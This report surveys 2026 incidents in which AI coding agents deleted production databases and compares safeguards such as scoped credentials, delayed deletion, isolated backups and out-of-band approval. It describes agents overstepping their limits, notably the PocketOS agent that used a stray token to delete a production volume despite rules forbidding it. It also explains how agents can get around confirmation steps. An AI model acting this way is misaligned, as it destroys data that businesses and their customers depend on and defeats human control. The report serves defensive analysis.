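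Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. The Decoder says these changes are hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation that the cause was simple user error. But they aren't strong evidence against that explanation, since a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), is the most detailed account of any of these losses. Grigorev runs the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. He wanted to move another website to AWS with Terraform. Claude Code advised keeping it separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's Terraform set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

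The agent ran Terraform and the AWS command line with access to both sites. Grigorev was following the session and could interrupt it, but he let the agent run Terraform commands itself, and the final command skipped Terraform's confirmation prompt.

Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the infrastructure it manages. Grigorev's was on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing systems and started creating duplicates of them. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the production platform.

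The agent then said it would use Terraform to destroy the resources, since Terraform had created them. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. Terraform destroyed everything listed in the old file, including the database, the network and the servers, and the automated snapshots were lost too.

As in Hossen's study, the danger came from a file that the command read. Grigorev thought he was approving the removal of duplicates. A list of the resources Terraform was about to destroy would have helped him much more than the name of the command.

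Nobody seems to dispute the main facts. Grigorev accepts the blame, and the AI Incident Database lists the same losses. He upgraded his AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud costs, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs the commands himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and created backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest automated backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

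### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page. The company's founder described the loss a day later in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

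The agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete production data. Restricting only the permissions of the credential meant for the staging task would therefore not have prevented the loss.

The gate that Crane describes consisted of written rules, in Cursor's instructions and the project's own, that prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them. The agent sent its request straight to Railway's API (the interface through which programs control the service) without using an MCP server. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, argues that Cursor requires approval for outside MCP tools unless the user has put them on an allowlist, and it assumes that the PocketOS team had turned this protection off. That protection probably didn't apply to the agent's direct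 request. Crane doesn't say how the team had configured Cursor's prompts for shell commands.

Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. Crane says this took nine seconds and also deleted the backups stored with the volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

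When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model's later account of its behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, calls the loss an access control failure. That diagnosis suits his company's business, but the path from a stray token to a deleted volume supports it.

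Railway's account differs from Crane's on three points, the first of which is whether tokens can be limited. Crane wrote that every token had full power over the API. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that tokens can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and that the token in this incident had the broadest scope because the process for creating it didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens restrict where a caller can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't say they restrict what it can do there. If they don't, a token limited to the production project could still have deleted that project's database.

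Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about backups. Crane concluded from Railway's documentation that deleting a volume destroys its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway separately keeps offsite copies for disasters such as a data centre failure.

PocketOS apparently lost no data for good. Crane's post appeared before Railway had recovered anything, but on 27 April Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data. Railway doesn't say which copy it used, but it could have been the hidden backups or the offsite ones.

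In the week after the loss, Railway changed its API so that owners can undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, as they already could in the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the incident as the reason. The company now delays deleting backups too, and has promised to clarify each token's scope. It also recommends its hosted MCP server, where the developer chooses which projects an agent can reach and no token is stored on disk. An agent could still misuse one of the server's tools or, as at PocketOS, send its request straight to the API, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

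### Cases with weaker evidence

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a website's production database (retold in Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). The agent was reworking the site's comparison pages. It had a direct connection to the database and permission to run commands and fix the database's structure without asking.

The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties before use, but the agent gave it the address of the production database instead. This reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. Much of the data was recovered from backups and other sources, but the developer still had to rebuild part of the site.

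The account rests on one person's post about a personal project, and neither Anthropic nor the database host has given its version. If it is accurate, a command that sounds like a comparison can empty a database, which is a problem for both approval prompts and automatic sorting of commands. Antipov recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default, and confirmation before structural changes. A test database fits this task best, because the developer wanted the agent to fix the structure and a read-only role would have prevented that.

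In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. TV4 first cited a technical fault. Its programme director then said that no independently acting AI agent was involved, and after an investigation the channel attributed the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff rather than AI.

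*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports the denial, while the headline of Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) leaves the question open. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, TV4 has not published details of its investigation. These reports don't establish that an agent caused the loss. But TV4 says that Mastiff's backup failed and that only the raw footage survived, so a working backup would have saved months of editing, whoever or whatever deleted the files.

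Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Amazon says that only one of the four involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) gives both Amazon's account and press reports about an internal document. An early version named changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but Amazon deleted that passage before staff met to discuss the document.

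If Amazon's version is right, a read-only role for the agent would not have helped, because the agent only gave advice and a person acted on it. An executive told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

### Cyera's collection of cases

These few stories can't show how common such losses are. The largest collection comes from the data security company Cyera. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from incident databases, the security press and community forums, dated September 2023 to May 2026. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of those, an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

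Halamish and Tokarev count 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real damage. These add up to 218, but there are only 188 cases in total. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. The 137 include 65 deletions, 30 disruptions of service, 23 cases of silently corrupted or invented data and 19 of financial harm. They attribute the vast majority of the deletions to coding agents that worked without confirmation gates.

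The collection contains only 27 cases from January to November 2025, and the count rises steeply from December. The rise doesn't show that each agent became more dangerous, because by then more people were using coding agents and the press had become more interested in their failures. The collection also leaves out losses that companies kept quiet. It can't show how often limits work, because the press rarely reports on an agent that was stopped from deleting a database by a role with narrow permissions.

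Some cases are less settled than the collection suggests. It follows the Financial Times's account of the Cost Explorer outage and omits Amazon's denial. It also says that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Crane had announced the recovery a month earlier.

Halamish and Tokarev published the collection for Cyera, whose products include Agent Guardian and AI Runtime Protection, so the company gains if readers find the problem alarming. Two weeks later, Cyera published *The Helpful Agent Problem*, in which Eisner (2026) examined 500 randomly sampled cases and found 219 that fitted a similar definition. It ends with a pitch for Cyera's services. Data leaks make up 24% of the second count, compared with about 10% of the categorised cases in the first. One of the second count's examples is a laboratory test that harmed no company. Both collections are useful for finding cases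 and seeing their variety, but not for estimating rates.

### Deletion that can be undone

Railway responded to the PocketOS loss with a limit that applies in the system holding the data, after that system has accepted the credential. When a caller asks the API to delete a volume, Railway now schedules the deletion for 48 hours later, and the owner can cancel it until then.

A delay like this applies no matter who sent the request or why, so it covers shell commands and MCP servers, and mistakes by both developers and agents. It also barely disrupts legitimate work. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out any authenticated request without asking for confirmation. A confirmation step would stop those scripts, but they can keep running under a delay. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the loss, so under the new rule PocketOS could probably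 have had its database back the same afternoon.

A delay before a deletion becomes permanent helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. A missing production database is obvious within minutes because the service stops, but a company may not open the backups in the storage example for a year. If the agent deleted them on a Friday, a 48-hour delay would end on Sunday, before anyone had looked. Data that people rarely read needs a much longer delay, or an alert to someone who will check.

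Railway's delay applies only to deleting whole volumes, so an agent that empties every table in a database, as in the July case, doesn't trigger it. For stored files, Grigorev turned on versioning in S3, which keeps earlier versions when somebody deletes or replaces a file. This protects the files only if the agent's credential can't delete the earlier versions too.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and it accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them through Dropbox.

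### Backups out of the credential's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credential can't delete it. At PocketOS, one request removed both the volume and Crane's access to its backups. At DataTalks.Club, the command that deleted the database also removed its automated snapshots.

In both cases the data survived because the provider held a copy that the customer couldn't see and that nobody could delete with the customer's credentials. A company should keep a copy of its own that those credentials can't delete. Neither customer could have counted on the provider's copy. Grigorev feared for hours that the data was gone for good, and more than 30 hours after the PocketOS deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

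The simplest arrangement is to keep backups in a separate account whose credentials are not on the developer's machine. The program that writes the backups needs permission to add new ones, but not to delete or replace old ones. Grigorev's new backups should survive a Terraform command that destroys everything in its state file, but an agent with broad access to the same AWS account could probably still find and delete them unless another rule prevents it.

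Backups also need testing. Mastiff's backup failed when the company needed it, and Grigorev admits that he had never tested a full restore before the loss. He now tests one every night, which also leaves a recent copy of the database ready to take over. The age of a backup matters too. The three-month-old copy got PocketOS running again, but without any of the bookings made since.

### Confirmation that the agent cannot supply

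Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His first example, typing the name of the volume, fails this test because an agent can do that as easily as it can send the request. His other examples are approval through a separate channel, a text message and an email. These work if the agent can't read the developer's messages, but on a laptop with an open mailbox it may well be able to.

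Deletion protection has the same weakness. It is a setting that somebody must switch off before the system will delete a resource. Grigorev points out that anyone can still switch it off from the command line, which his agent was using.

A stronger version would send the details to a person's phone or to a colleague, and hold the deletion in the target system until an answer came back through that channel. The message should name the account, the environment and the data, since the PocketOS agent apparently mistook a production volume for a staging one. AWS's peer review for production access follows a similar principle, provided the reviewer is a person and not an agent using a colleague's account, as happened at Bashi AI.

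Railway's staged changes feature comes close. It collects modifications to a project and shows the differences, and nothing takes effect until someone deploys them. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's own agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. But an outside agent whose token lets it deploy could presumably approve its own changes.

People can also approve dangerous requests, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Asking people to confirm before production data is deleted should work better, because such requests are rare and easy to describe, but none of these companies has measured whether it does.

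### Which limits would have helped

The table shows each limit on its own, with everything else unchanged. Entries that begin with "In fact" report what happened. The other entries are untested inferences from the accounts of each loss. "Narrower credential" means every credential the agent could reach was limited to its task.

| Loss | Narrower credential | Approval by a person outside the session | Delayed deletion | Backup out of reach |
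|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer | Would have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it | Might have shortened the outage | Little effect; the reports mention no lost data |
| DataTalks.Club | Would have saved the course platform | Would have stopped it if the request listed the resources | Would have shortened the outage | In fact, AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours |
| PocketOS | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it if the request named the production data | Would have shortened the outage | In fact, Railway recovered the data within about three days |
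| Claude Opus 5 project | Would have stopped it if limited to a test database | Doubtful, because the command looked like a comparison | No effect, because the volume remained | In fact, backups restored part of the data |
| *The Challenge* (cause disputed) | Unknown | Unknown | Would have saved the edit if someone noticed in time | Would have saved the edit; in fact, the backup failed |
| Amazon retail site (one incident) | No effect, because an engineer acted | Might have caught the bad advice | No effect; the reports mention no deletion | No effect; the reports mention no lost data |
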